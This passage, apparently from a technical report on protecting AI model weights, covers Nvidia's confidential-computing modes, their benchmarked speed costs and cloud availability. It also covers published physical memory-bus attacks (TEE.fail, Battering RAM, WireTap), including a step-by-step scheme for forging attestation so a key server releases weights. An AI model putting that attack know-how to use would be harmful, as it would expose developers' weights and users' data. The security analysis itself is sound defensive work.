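Splitting the model across several virtual machines has a similar problem. GPUs that share a model exchange partial results many times for every token they produce. Confidential machines could not use the direct network paths between GPUs in different servers, so the data had to go through the CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues put the resulting limit at 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without confidential mode. They say that encrypting the network traffic, which the developer also had to do, can reduce performance by up to 90%.

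The services therefore suited a hospital or bank that wanted to run a mid-sized model on private records. OpenAI's published test on Azure used Whisper, a far smaller model than the ones behind ChatGPT.

### Eight GPUs in one virtual machine

Most large models run on servers with eight GPUs joined by NVLink. Nvidia's 2023 design encrypted the traffic between GPUs, which reduced the GPUs' throughput. In 2025 Nvidia declared a simpler design, Protected PCIe, ready for production in *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*. Nvidia offered it for boards with eight H100s or eight H200s, both from the Hopper generation.

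In this mode the hypervisor assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one confidential virtual machine. Data is still encrypted between the CPU and the GPUs, but not between the GPUs. No other customer's GPU shares these links, because a single customer controls the whole group. The attestation reports cover the switches as well as the GPUs, so the customer can check how the host has configured them.

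Nvidia removed the NVLink encryption to improve performance, so someone who opens the server and taps those links can read whatever crosses them. When a model is answering users, this traffic is mainly partial results, which are less directly valuable than the weights but can reveal users' data. Nertney's white paper had cited tapping PCIe or NVLink connections as an example of an attack that the H100's encryption would defeat. In the eight-GPU mode, the encryption defeats this attack only on PCIe.

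In its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia (2025) limited the mode to air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and listed no support for key rotation, so customers still had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. Full confidential mode, which had stronger protections, was still limited to one GPU per virtual machine, though Nvidia described that limit as temporary. The same release was the first to support several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU.

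The eight-GPU mode made it possible to protect much larger models, but not the biggest ones. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total and eight H200s have 1,128 GB, so a terabyte of weights would not fit on the H100 server and would barely fit on the H200 server. Larger models need several servers, and Nvidia listed its technology for direct transfers between GPUs in different servers as incompatible with confidential computing.

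Customers also had trouble finding the multi-GPU mode in the large clouds. Google featured it in its 2024 announcement, but its release notes up to September 2026 list no confidential H100 machine with more than one GPU. Smaller specialists moved sooner. Tinfoil, which runs AI models for customers inside confidential hardware, says it spent a year measuring such servers with partners including Meta.

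### How much speed confidential mode costs

Confidential mode adds delay when data or commands cross between the CPU and the GPU, but it does not slow the GPU's arithmetic. Tasks that constantly move data should therefore lose much more speed than tasks that do a lot of arithmetic for each crossing. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* puts performance at 98% of the unprotected level, but independent tests found that the slowdown depends heavily on the workload.

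Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on H100s rented from Azure, with and without confidential mode, varying the prompt length and batch size. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%, with smaller losses when the GPU had more work to do. An earlier benchmark, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found a loss close to zero for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on an H100.

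*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports worse results for Google's service. With requests sent at a fixed rate, confidential mode cut total throughput by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower figure.) The first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive. Under heavier load with the larger model, the protected machine reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one kept improving up to about 40. The paper suggests reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

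The larger model lost more, which is surprising. One possible reason is that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic than its size suggests. Wang and colleagues did not measure the transfers and could not identify the cause. They also ran the machine with Secure Boot off, so they tested its speed but not a complete security setup.

Software accounts for some of the variation. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, written for Tinfoil, which incurs this overhead on every request it serves, Verma and Drean (2026) measured a loss on a single H200 of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter model. They recommend planning for a loss of about 14% on busy Hopper servers. On the newer Blackwell GPUs, they found that adapting the engine to confidential mode could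 reduce the added delay between tokens from about 30% to about 1%, mainly by moving work off the path that waits for the GPU.

Verma and Drean also tested training by fine-tuning a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on eight H200s. Throughput fell by 18% when they updated all the weights and by 32% when they trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination. Even with NVLink unencrypted, each small exchange between GPUs took 9 to 13 microseconds longer than normal, although large transfers kept 94% of their speed. They ran each training test once per mode, so small differences between their figures mean little.

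Confidential mode slows a service more when it has to swap models in and out of GPU memory. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) sent requests for three models to a virtual machine with one H100, with and without confidential mode. The models took up 16 to 27 GB each, and only one was kept in GPU memory at a time. In 20-minute runs, the unprotected machine processed 45 to 70% more requests, so confidential mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. With a 40-second deadline, the protected machine answered about half its requests in time and the unprotected one about 70%. With 80 seconds, both answered more than 90%. Most of the difference came from encrypting and decrypting the weights each time a model was loaded.

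### Loading a terabyte of weights

In 2023 Nvidia measured about 4 GB per second between the CPU and an H100 in confidential mode, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt. Verma and Drean measured 55.7 GB per second without protection, on a newer Blackwell server whose link is about as fast as the H100's. Moving a terabyte (1,000 GB) over one such link would take:

- with encryption, 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 seconds, or a little over four minutes
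- without encryption, 1,000 ÷ 55.7 = 18 seconds.

No single H100 can hold a terabyte, so the developer would divide the weights among several GPUs. If the CPU could sustain 4 GB per second to each of eight H200s at once, the encrypted transfer would take about 31 seconds, compared with just over two without encryption, which is the same ratio of roughly 14 to 1.

Four minutes hardly matters to a service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it matters more to a company that switches models often, adds servers to meet a surge in demand, or restarts its virtual machines to get new keys. Loading can also take much longer than the link speed implies, because the software has to read the weights from storage and prepare them. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a standard loader took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model on a Blackwell server in confidential mode, although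 the hardware could have moved the data in well under a minute.

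## Extending protection to whole racks: Blackwell, Vera Rubin and rival accelerators

Nvidia announced the Blackwell generation in March 2024, a month before it declared the H100's confidential mode ready for production. Blackwell's new circuits address two of the H100's limits. Eight H100s could share a protected model only if the traffic between them was unencrypted, and all data moving between the CPU and a GPU had to pass through a bounce buffer. By the spring of 2026, customers could encrypt the links between eight Blackwell GPUs, but the bounce buffer was still in use.

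### Encrypted links and direct access to memory

The H100's full confidential mode had to pass every transfer between GPUs through copy engines. Blackwell instead encrypts traffic on the NVLink connection, and one GPU's compute cores can read and write another GPU's memory directly.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an update of Nvidia's earlier white paper, describes a mode in which one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight Blackwell GPUs. Someone who taps an NVLink connection in that mode collects only encrypted data, whereas a tap in the H100's eight-GPU mode could collect unencrypted data.

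Direct access would replace the bounce buffer, using two industry standards. With TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), the confidential virtual machine and the GPU establish trust, and the GPU can then exchange data with the virtual machine without a staging area. With IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), circuits at both ends of the PCIe link encrypt the data that crosses it. Nvidia can't deliver the feature alone, because the CPU must support both standards as well as the GPU, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through.

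The gain could be large. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB per second between the CPU and one B200, a Blackwell data-center GPU, in confidential mode. Using more CPU threads slowed transfers to the GPU, to 7.8 GB per second with eight threads and 5.4 with sixteen, because the software runs each GPU's encryption on a single core. They also report 3.5 GB per second for transfers to the GPU, compared with 51.6 without protection, and do not explain why this rate is so far below the 10 GB per second they measured.

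Blackwell also brought confidential mode to the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, which keeps its memory in separate chips outside the GPU package, where a probe could reach the wiring. Nvidia says this card encrypts the data that moves between the GPU and those chips. The B200, like the H100, has high-bandwidth memory inside the package.

### What customers could use, and when

Two Nvidia documents from August 2025 conflict on how much of this was ready. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper lists the multi-GPU Blackwell mode among those Nvidia "currently supports". According to the release notes, that mode is only for Hopper, and a confidential virtual machine can use only one Blackwell GPU, with a bounce buffer. The white paper describes automatic replacement of encryption keys, while the release notes list key rotation as unsupported on Blackwell. The white paper is also inconsistent about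 direct access, which it describes in one place as available to customers with suitable hardware and software and in another as a future alternative.

The release notes are the better guide because they list the software versions a customer would install. They imply that 17 months after the announcement, a customer who wanted a production-ready confidential B200 got roughly what the H100 had offered in April 2024, on a faster chip with more memory. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, enough for at most about 90 billion parameters at two bytes each, so storing a terabyte of weights would take six B200s.

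In September 2025 no cloud company offered Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. The first services appeared the following spring:

- In March 2026 the cloud company Corvex began running servers with eight B200s in confidential mode, using Intel TDX and encrypted traffic between the GPUs. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) counts it among the first companies to do so.
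- In April 2026 Nvidia and Google announced confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs on Google Cloud.
- By July, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026), Google had a preview running in all its regions. These machines, called Confidential G4, use the RTX PRO 6000, so they did not give customers the eight linked B200s that a large model needs.

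In a post dated July 2026, Nvidia says the B200 and its successor, the B300, support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. Corvex's deployment suggests that the software was ready by March.

| Milestone | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2022 | March 2024 |
| Vendor release for one GPU | April 2024 (25 months) | August 2025 or earlier (at most 17 months) |
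| Vendor support for eight GPUs in one virtual machine | 2025, NVLink unencrypted (about 3 years) | Between August 2025 and March 2026, NVLink encrypted (17 to 24 months) |
| First service from one of the largest clouds | Azure, general release, September 2024 (30 months) | Google, preview by July 2026 (at most 28 months) |
| Vendor support for a 72-GPU rack | Not offered | October 2026 (31 months) |

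Nvidia did its part much faster for Blackwell than it had for Hopper. It could reuse much of its earlier work, and the August 2025 release notes list the same attestation tools and CPU requirements for both generations. The largest clouds did not speed up as much. Google released only a preview, which came a few months sooner after Blackwell's announcement than Azure's finished service had come after the H100's.

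Dell and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, now use Nvidia's confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary model weights that run on other people's premises, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Nvidia also reports that Apple is using the technology on Google Cloud to expand Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too large for a phone.

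### How much speed Blackwell loses

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai. They used one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s, and ran each test with and without the GPUs' confidential mode and Intel TDX. Everything else stayed the same, including the disks, model files and GPUs. They rebooted the server between runs because a GPU could otherwise stay in a bad state. An early test without rebooting had shown a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%. They measured only speed, not whether the protections work.

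Two causes explain most of the performance loss on a single GPU. The first is the extra time it takes to send the GPU commands. Confidential mode encrypts each command the CPU sends to start work on the GPU, which raised the time per command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model, the CPU issued about 181 commands for each step that generated a token. The step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When the researchers recorded the sequence as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays after a single command, the protected step took only 4% longer than the unprotected one.

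Production software falls between these extremes. The popular serving program vLLM records the sequence in many pieces and still issues about 185 commands per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model answering eight requests at a time, its throughput fell by a third.

Asad and Grunseid predict the delay by multiplying the number of commands per step by 12 microseconds. This fits the vLLM result but accounts for only about 60% of the extra time in their own synthetic test, where the predicted increase for 181 commands was 2.2 milliseconds and the measured increase was 3.7 milliseconds. The rule is probably better for finding the cause of a slowdown than for predicting its size.

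The other cause is that the GPU sits idle between steps. An ordinary serving program lets the GPU start the next step while the CPU is still copying the previous token, but confidential mode forces the program to finish the copy first. With the serving program SGLang and an 8-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 34 to 39%. Moving the copy to a separate thread, along with related patches, removed nearly all of the loss. With these changes, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost less than 1% at every request load tested, though it still lost 6.5% at one of ten combinations of prompt and answer length. Verma and Drean also found that this kind of change recovered most of the lost speed.

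Encrypted NVLink is harder to fix in software because the work happens in the hardware. Direct copies between GPUs lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth, and small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds, up from 3.7. For the operation that combines partial results across GPUs, the rate fell from 185 to 156 GB per second. (The paper gives this loss as 10%, but the figures work out to 16%.)

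A model spends only part of its time exchanging data, so the overall loss is smaller. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion for each token. Spread over eight GPUs, it lost about 3% of its throughput in repeated runs with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Spread over four, it lost 1.5% and delivered 94% of the eight-GPU speed. The loss was larger with shorter answers, at about 14% for 256-token answers. The GPUs exchange most of their data while they process the prompt, so the slowdown affects a larger share of the total work when answers are short.

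Training slowed down more. With eight GPUs, each step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a similarly sized model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. Using a lower-precision number format, which speeds up the arithmetic but not the communication, increased the first model's slowdown to 24%. The paper's headline range of 10 to 13% excludes this result.

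Nvidia's own benchmark on a B300 server gives similar results for inference. Nvidia ran Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, at seven request loads and two prompt lengths. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, and the protected server reached the advertised 98% of normal throughput in only two of the fourteen settings. The losses averaged about 5% with short prompts and 3% with long ones.

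None of these tests went beyond one server. Asad and Grunseid report that data moving between servers still had to go through the CPUs, as it did on the H100. This makes it harder to use separate servers for reading prompts and writing answers, a common way to run large services. In mid-2026, they wrote that TDISP could let the data bypass the CPUs if both the GPU and the network card supported it, but that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their setup.

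### Seventy-two GPUs in one protected domain

Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 TB of usable memory, enough for a terabyte of weights but not for the largest models plus the working data of many users. To accommodate these larger workloads, Nvidia is extending protection from the server to the whole rack. At the CES trade show in January 2026, it announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs. VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every bus across the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink connections, and called it the first rack-scale platform to do so.

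Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a unified security domain. A developer could split one model across all 72 GPUs and keep the partial results on protected links. On Blackwell servers, the partial results of a model too large for eight GPUs have to leave the protected group and cross the network through the CPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the rack's high-bandwidth memory as 20.7 TB. At two bytes per parameter, that is room for about 10 trillion parameters, before counting working data. The domain ends at the edge of the rack, so a training run spread over thousands of GPUs would still need separate protection for the network between racks.

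The change of CPU also affects the schedule. The H100 and B200 needed confidential virtual machines from AMD or Intel, and Google's H100 service had to wait for Intel. In a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia makes the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them, so it depends less on other companies' release dates. Nvidia credits NVLink and NVLink-C2C, its direct connection between the CPU and GPU, for what it calls near-unencrypted performance across the rack. Asad and Grunseid's tests covered only Blackwell, so they can't confirm that claim. A developer that uses these racks has to trust Nvidia for parts that AMD or Intel used to supply.

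Cloud customers could first rent Vera Rubin racks in October 2026, nine months after the announcement. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, says it was the first provider to bring up and validate one. Google had announced its own Rubin machines in April as bare-metal instances, which are whole servers rented without Google's virtualization software.

It is less clear that customers could use the protections from the first day. Nvidia counts Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, but Rubin covers several machines. The company extended support to more systems on 21 October. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, lists two eight-GPU Rubin systems with Intel or AMD processors and the 72-GPU Blackwell rack, but not the Vera Rubin NVL72. The October date is therefore evidence that customers could rent the rack, but it does not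 establish that they could run it in confidential mode. The H100's production software for confidential computing came about a year and a half after the chip.

### Confidential Bare Metal

The same announcement introduced a way of using confidential computing that Nvidia designed for the companies with the most valuable weights. Confidential virtual machines suit customers who rent part of a server, but many frontier developers rent whole servers. Lambda, which rents GPUs to AI companies, says its largest customers have chosen bare-metal servers for predictable hardware behavior and direct control of firmware. Some run large services on sensitive data and want no extra software between their programs and the hardware. Others operate their own clouds and need the rented machines to fit into them. These customers would have had to give up some of that control to use the earlier confidential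 products.

According to Sina's report, Confidential Bare Metal is aimed at frontier model developers who want to run sensitive work on servers owned by cloud companies or other businesses. The developer installs and runs all the software on a dedicated server, from the host operating system up. Chip-level isolation and access controls prevent the owner of the building and machines from accessing the model weights, and attestation lets the developer check the environment for itself.

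This removes the infrastructure provider from the trusted part of the system. A confidential virtual machine also excludes the provider, but by shielding the customer's software from a hypervisor that the provider still runs. On bare metal, the provider has no hypervisor on the server. The developer's own host software replaces it, and Nvidia states in its documentation that this software and the developer's administrators "remain trusted".

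That makes the weights harder to protect, because an operating system that manages a whole server is a large body of code, and a flaw anywhere in its privileged parts could expose the model. A dishonest employee of the developer with administrator rights is also inside the boundary, as is an intruder who steals that employee's credentials. Confidential Bare Metal therefore suits a developer that trusts its own staff but not the data center's operator. To reach RAND's SL4, which requires that only audited, signed code run in the protected environment, the developer would have to restrict what its own administrators can do.

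Sina lists several companies that offer or plan to offer the technology:

- Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service.
- Google Cloud is extending its support to A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell rack of 72 GPUs.
- CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale support Nvidia's confidential computing.
- Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo will supply certified servers.

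These commitments differ in strength. Cohere's is a plan, and a commitment to support confidential computing in general could refer to confidential virtual machines or containers, which Nvidia also offers. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, its existing encrypted service puts the model in a confidential virtual machine with an attested Nvidia GPU. The announcement shows that Nvidia had a product for frontier developers in October 2026, but not that developers could already rent it from all of these clouds.

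Confidential computing also came late to the Blackwell racks, which many developers had bought to run their largest models. It arrived about two and a half years after Nvidia announced Blackwell. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed an Intel or AMD processor with confidential virtual machines as a requirement, which excluded the 72-GPU racks because they use Nvidia's Grace CPU.

### AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft

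Developers also run their models on chips from companies other than Nvidia. In early 2026 elsiejang1 surveyed the accelerators that power American frontier labs and found that only Nvidia's appeared to offer confidential computing on the chip itself.

| Accelerator | Protection available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct GPUs | AMD's SEV-TIO can connect the GPU to a confidential virtual machine over an encrypted PCIe link | A protected environment on the GPU |
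| Google TPUs | The seventh generation has an on-chip root of trust and secure boot; Google also offers confidential virtual machines on the CPU | Accelerator-level confidential computing |
| AWS Trainium | Amazon's Nitro system isolates customers and can check the software before it releases the key to the weights | Confidential computing on the accelerator |
| Microsoft Maia | No confirmed confidential mode | Public evidence of accelerator-level protection |

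AMD has come closest to Nvidia's approach. Its version of direct device access, SEV-TIO, uses TDISP, the standard that Blackwell also supports. SEV-TIO protects the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but the GPU has no protected environment of its own, so security depends on the CPU's TEE and the link. Elsiejang1 cites a 2025 paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs that treats this kind of bridging from the CPU as a fallback, and warns that side-channel attacks may defeat it.

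Among Nvidia's rivals, the evidence on confidential computing is strongest for Google. At an October 2025 workshop, a Google representative confirmed to elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support it. Blog posts about the seventh-generation TPU had suggested otherwise, probably because the chip has a root of trust. A root of trust alone does not stop the host from reading the chip's memory.

For Trainium, elsiejang1 relied on public documents, which do not show memory encryption on the chip. That is an imperfect test, because the H100 supports confidential computing without encrypting its high-bandwidth memory. A better test is whether the accelerator can isolate its memory from the host and sign a report that proves it has done so. Amazon's Nitro system can attest to the software on the CPU side, and its isolated environments, Nitro Enclaves, have historically run only on the CPU.

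Elsiejang1's survey has no separate entry for Microsoft's Maia. The confidential accelerators Microsoft is known to rent to Azure customers are made by Nvidia. Developers have no basis for relying on Maia to protect weights unless Microsoft supplies its own evidence.

These gaps matter to a company such as Anthropic, which trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Weights that are protected on a Blackwell server are exposed when the company loads the same model onto a chip without the feature. Elsiejang1 points out that a lab can keep its most sensitive weights on protected hardware, but that this gets harder as it uses more kinds of chips. Adding the feature to a new chip would also take years. The Google representative thought that more demand might put it on the TPU roadmap. Chips usually take two to three years to go from concept to tapeout, so a TPU design started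 in October 2025 would reach tapeout between late 2027 and late 2028, and would then still need manufacturing and testing.

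## Physical attacks that the products do not claim to stop

Encrypted links and rack-wide security domains protect a model against hostile host software and cable taps between chips. They rely on the CPU to protect its own memory, and their protection does not extend inside the accelerator package. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU's memory protection. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from protected environments on current Intel and AMD server processors. They then used an Intel key to make an unprotected program appear to be running on a confidential Nvidia GPU. Intel and AMD responded that they had never promised to stop such attacks.

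### How repeated ciphertext gives a secret away

A confidential virtual machine keeps most of its data in the server's main memory, on modules that plug into the motherboard. The processor encrypts whatever it sends to them, so anyone who records the traffic collects only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data. Intel's and AMD's server processors use deterministic encryption for this. The ciphertext C depends only on the key K, the memory address A and the data P:

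C = E(K, A, P)

The key stays the same for as long as the virtual machine runs. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires twice, so an observer can tell, without decrypting anything, that the value was repeated.

An observer who can see the ciphertexts can recover data that has few possible values. If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, only two ciphertexts ever appear there. Once the observer works out which one means yes, they can read the answer from every later write. Intel (2026) calls this a dictionary attack. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, and the observer can compile a separate dictionary for each block.

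Model weights are a poor target for this method because each block holds eight two-byte parameters, whose combinations rarely repeat, and the weights do not change while the model runs. According to Intel's paper, the encryption hides data from an attacker who sees each ciphertext only once. Cryptographic keys are random too, but programs use them a piece at a time. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's signing program first fills a small table with precomputed values, then reads entries chosen by successive pieces of the secret key. An observer who has seen the encrypted form of each entry can recognize which one the program reads and so learn that piece. If a program handled a 256-bit key four bits at a time, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 recognized reads would give the whole key.

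Intel's first version of SGX, on PC processors, had stronger memory encryption. It mixed in a value that changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time it was written. It could protect only 512 MB of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. Server customers wanted up to a terabyte, and the stronger method would have slowed the machine too much at that size. For servers, Intel dropped both the changing value and the protection against an attacker who puts old data back into memory.

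### Three attacks on the memory bus

The TEE.fail team (Chuang and colleagues) placed a device between a memory module and its slot and read the traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but the team built theirs from secondhand equipment. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system to steer the protected program's secrets through the one memory channel under observation. An intruder working over the network cannot plug in the device, but the company that operates the server already has both physical access and control of the operating system.

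| Attack | Memory type | What the device does | Processors affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same location | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon; AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Protected data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads traffic | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | Forged attestation for SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads traffic | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Forged attestation for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

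Battering RAM and WireTap came out about a month before TEE.fail and work only on DDR4, the older generation of server memory. The Georgia Tech and Purdue group also produced WireTap. Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven and partners including the University of Birmingham, and its device cost less than 50 euros. The device both reads and alters memory traffic, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor does not guard. Intel's firmware checks for such overlapping addresses before it turns on confidential computing, but that check cannot catch an overlap created later.

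Within weeks, TEE.fail showed that these attacks also work without a laboratory on DDR5, the faster memory in newer servers. Those servers include the ones that host confidential GPUs. Google's confidential H100 machines, for example, use Sapphire Rapids processors, which belong to the 4th Xeon generation that Intel lists as affected.

Chuang and colleagues tested 5th-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 machines. On the Intel machine, they recovered the key that attestation relies on under both SGX and TDX, from a processor that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. On the AMD machine, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 that prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but the attack used a probe on the wires and did not need the hypervisor. OpenSSL's signing routine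 takes the same time whatever the key is. This protects against timing attacks, but it did not stop the probe.

A third experiment targeted Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers share one master key inside SGX. The researchers read a node's private key from its protected memory and used it to get the master key, without using Intel's attestation key. Stronger protection for Intel's attestation software would not have prevented this, because any program that handles a key in the same way is vulnerable to the same attack.

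### How a CPU attack undermines a GPU's guarantee

An attacker does not have to probe the GPU or its links, because identical data in the main memory of the CPU that drives the GPU can produce identical ciphertext. On PCIe, the counter that lets Nvidia reject replayed messages also makes identical messages encrypt differently. In Nvidia's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur call repeated ciphertext on that bus "unacceptable" because it could teach an attacker about the system.

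TEE.fail instead defeats the check that a customer makes before sending anything secret. Suppose a developer's server releases the key to its weights only after receiving valid reports from the CPU and the GPU. An operator who has extracted an Intel key from one machine could set up an ordinary server with no protection and proceed as follows:

1. The operator signs a CPU report stating that the developer's approved software is running in a confidential virtual machine.
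2. It obtains a report from a genuine Nvidia GPU in some other computer and passes it on as its own.
3. The developer's server checks both signatures, finds them valid and releases the key, and the weights end up in memory that the operator can read.

The random number in the developer's request does not prevent the second step, because the genuine GPU can include it in a new report. Nvidia's report identifies the GPU and its firmware, but not the virtual machine that the GPU is serving. Normally the CPU's report fills this gap by showing that the confidential virtual machine runs trustworthy software, which checks which GPU it is connected to. Once the operator can forge the CPU's report, the developer has no proof that the GPU is connected to the server.

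Chuang and colleagues carried out this deception on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in confidential virtual machines. They ran a programming notebook and a front end for a language model without any protection, yet both passed Nvidia's attestation. Goodin reports that the weakness affects the H100, H200, B100 and B200. The researchers did not steal a model's weights, but a key server that accepts any up-to-date Intel processor would rely on the same check that they defeated.

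Interposer attacks normally threaten one machine at a time. But an operator who steals an attestation key can use it to sign reports for other computers, including ones with another company's processors. A developer that accepts every genuine Intel processor is then only as safe as the least protected one. Binding the GPU's report to a virtual machine would prevent an attacker from using a GPU report from another machine, though the attacker could still read secrets from the CPU's memory.

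### What the chipmakers answered

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that a complete defense would add a great deal to the cost of owning a server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that no mitigations are planned, as does the company's bulletin on Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD added that SEV-SNP can help against someone who removes memory modules from a powered-off machine. Intel's technical paper rates protection against physical attackers as partial for reading data and nonexistent for replaying it.

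Nvidia's position is less clear. It told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. Yet its August 2025 white paper lists stopping interposers on the CPU's memory as a goal, and TEE.fail uses such an interposer, which a hobbyist can build. The white paper leaves protecting that memory to the CPU makers, both of which exclude the attack, so a developer who read only Nvidia's document would have expected a defense that no supplier provided.

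Marketing adds to the confusion. Goodin quotes Nvidia as promising protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers", and an Anthropic post as saying that the protected environment includes defenses against physical attacks. He counted more than a dozen other organizations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false. Some of these companies add their own defenses. Meta told him that its WhatsApp system would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attacker could extract secrets from AMD's environment.

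A company may release a fix for an attack that its threat model excludes. In December 2025, AMD released firmware against an attack, separate from the memory attacks, that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the processor's security controller. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places this attack outside the threat model too and describes the fix as an extra layer of defense. For the memory attacks, Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in instructions) can alter the encryption engine, so a full fix requires new processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a full fix is not realistic as of 2026.

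Software can make the attack harder in the meantime by adding data that changes on every write. The researchers suggest storing a 64-bit counter beside each 64 bits of data before encryption. This doubles the memory the data takes up, which is tolerable for a few keys but a large overhead for everything else. Intel warns that random data added only once does not help much, because the observer can still build the dictionary, though it will be larger.

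### When guards are enough

The chipmakers in effect leave physical security to the data center. Whether that is adequate depends on whom the developer is trying to keep out.

The exclusion of physical attacks matters fairly little to a developer that rents from one of the largest clouds and worries about a corrupt administrator or a burglar. Goodin describes physical security at these companies as extremely robust. An administrator who works remotely cannot install the device, and a technician on the floor usually does not control the host's operating system. The protected environment stops an administrator who acts alone, and locked cages, escorts and cameras restrict the technician.

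The exclusion of physical attacks matters far more if the operator is the adversary, since the guards then work for the attacker. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would rule out physical access "when it's the entire point". Blockchains are the clearest example, because many of them let anyone join with a server at home. An AI developer faces the same problem when it puts a model on a customer's premises or rents hardware from a small company it cannot vet. Nvidia sells confidential computing on Blackwell partly for use on customers' premises.

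Inspection can also miss these attacks. The attacker can unplug the device after extracting the key, so a later visitor may find an ordinary server. Seals would show that someone had opened the case, but the operator can use a key extracted from a machine in one building to sign reports for machines in another, where every seal is intact.

Attestation does not show the customer where a server is. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that he could not tell whether a machine was in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". Since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have begun to verify that a processor belongs to a known cloud, or to accept only listed processors in secure locations. Secret Network had already restricted its system to approved computers and stopped admitting new ones. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related scheme, in which organizations endorse particular machines.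 An AI developer could do the same for the servers it rents. This would defeat the forged reports described above unless the attacker had taken the key from a listed machine.

These measures require some of the trust in the operator that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. They also do not protect against a government that orders an honest cloud company to attack its own customer, because the server would still be in the right building, on the approved list, and under guard. Goodin notes that it is unclear whether governments could compel the large clouds to do this. A developer that wants to resist the most capable states has to allow for the possibility, which is why RAND calls for a protected environment that withstands physical attack.

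### Inside the accelerator package

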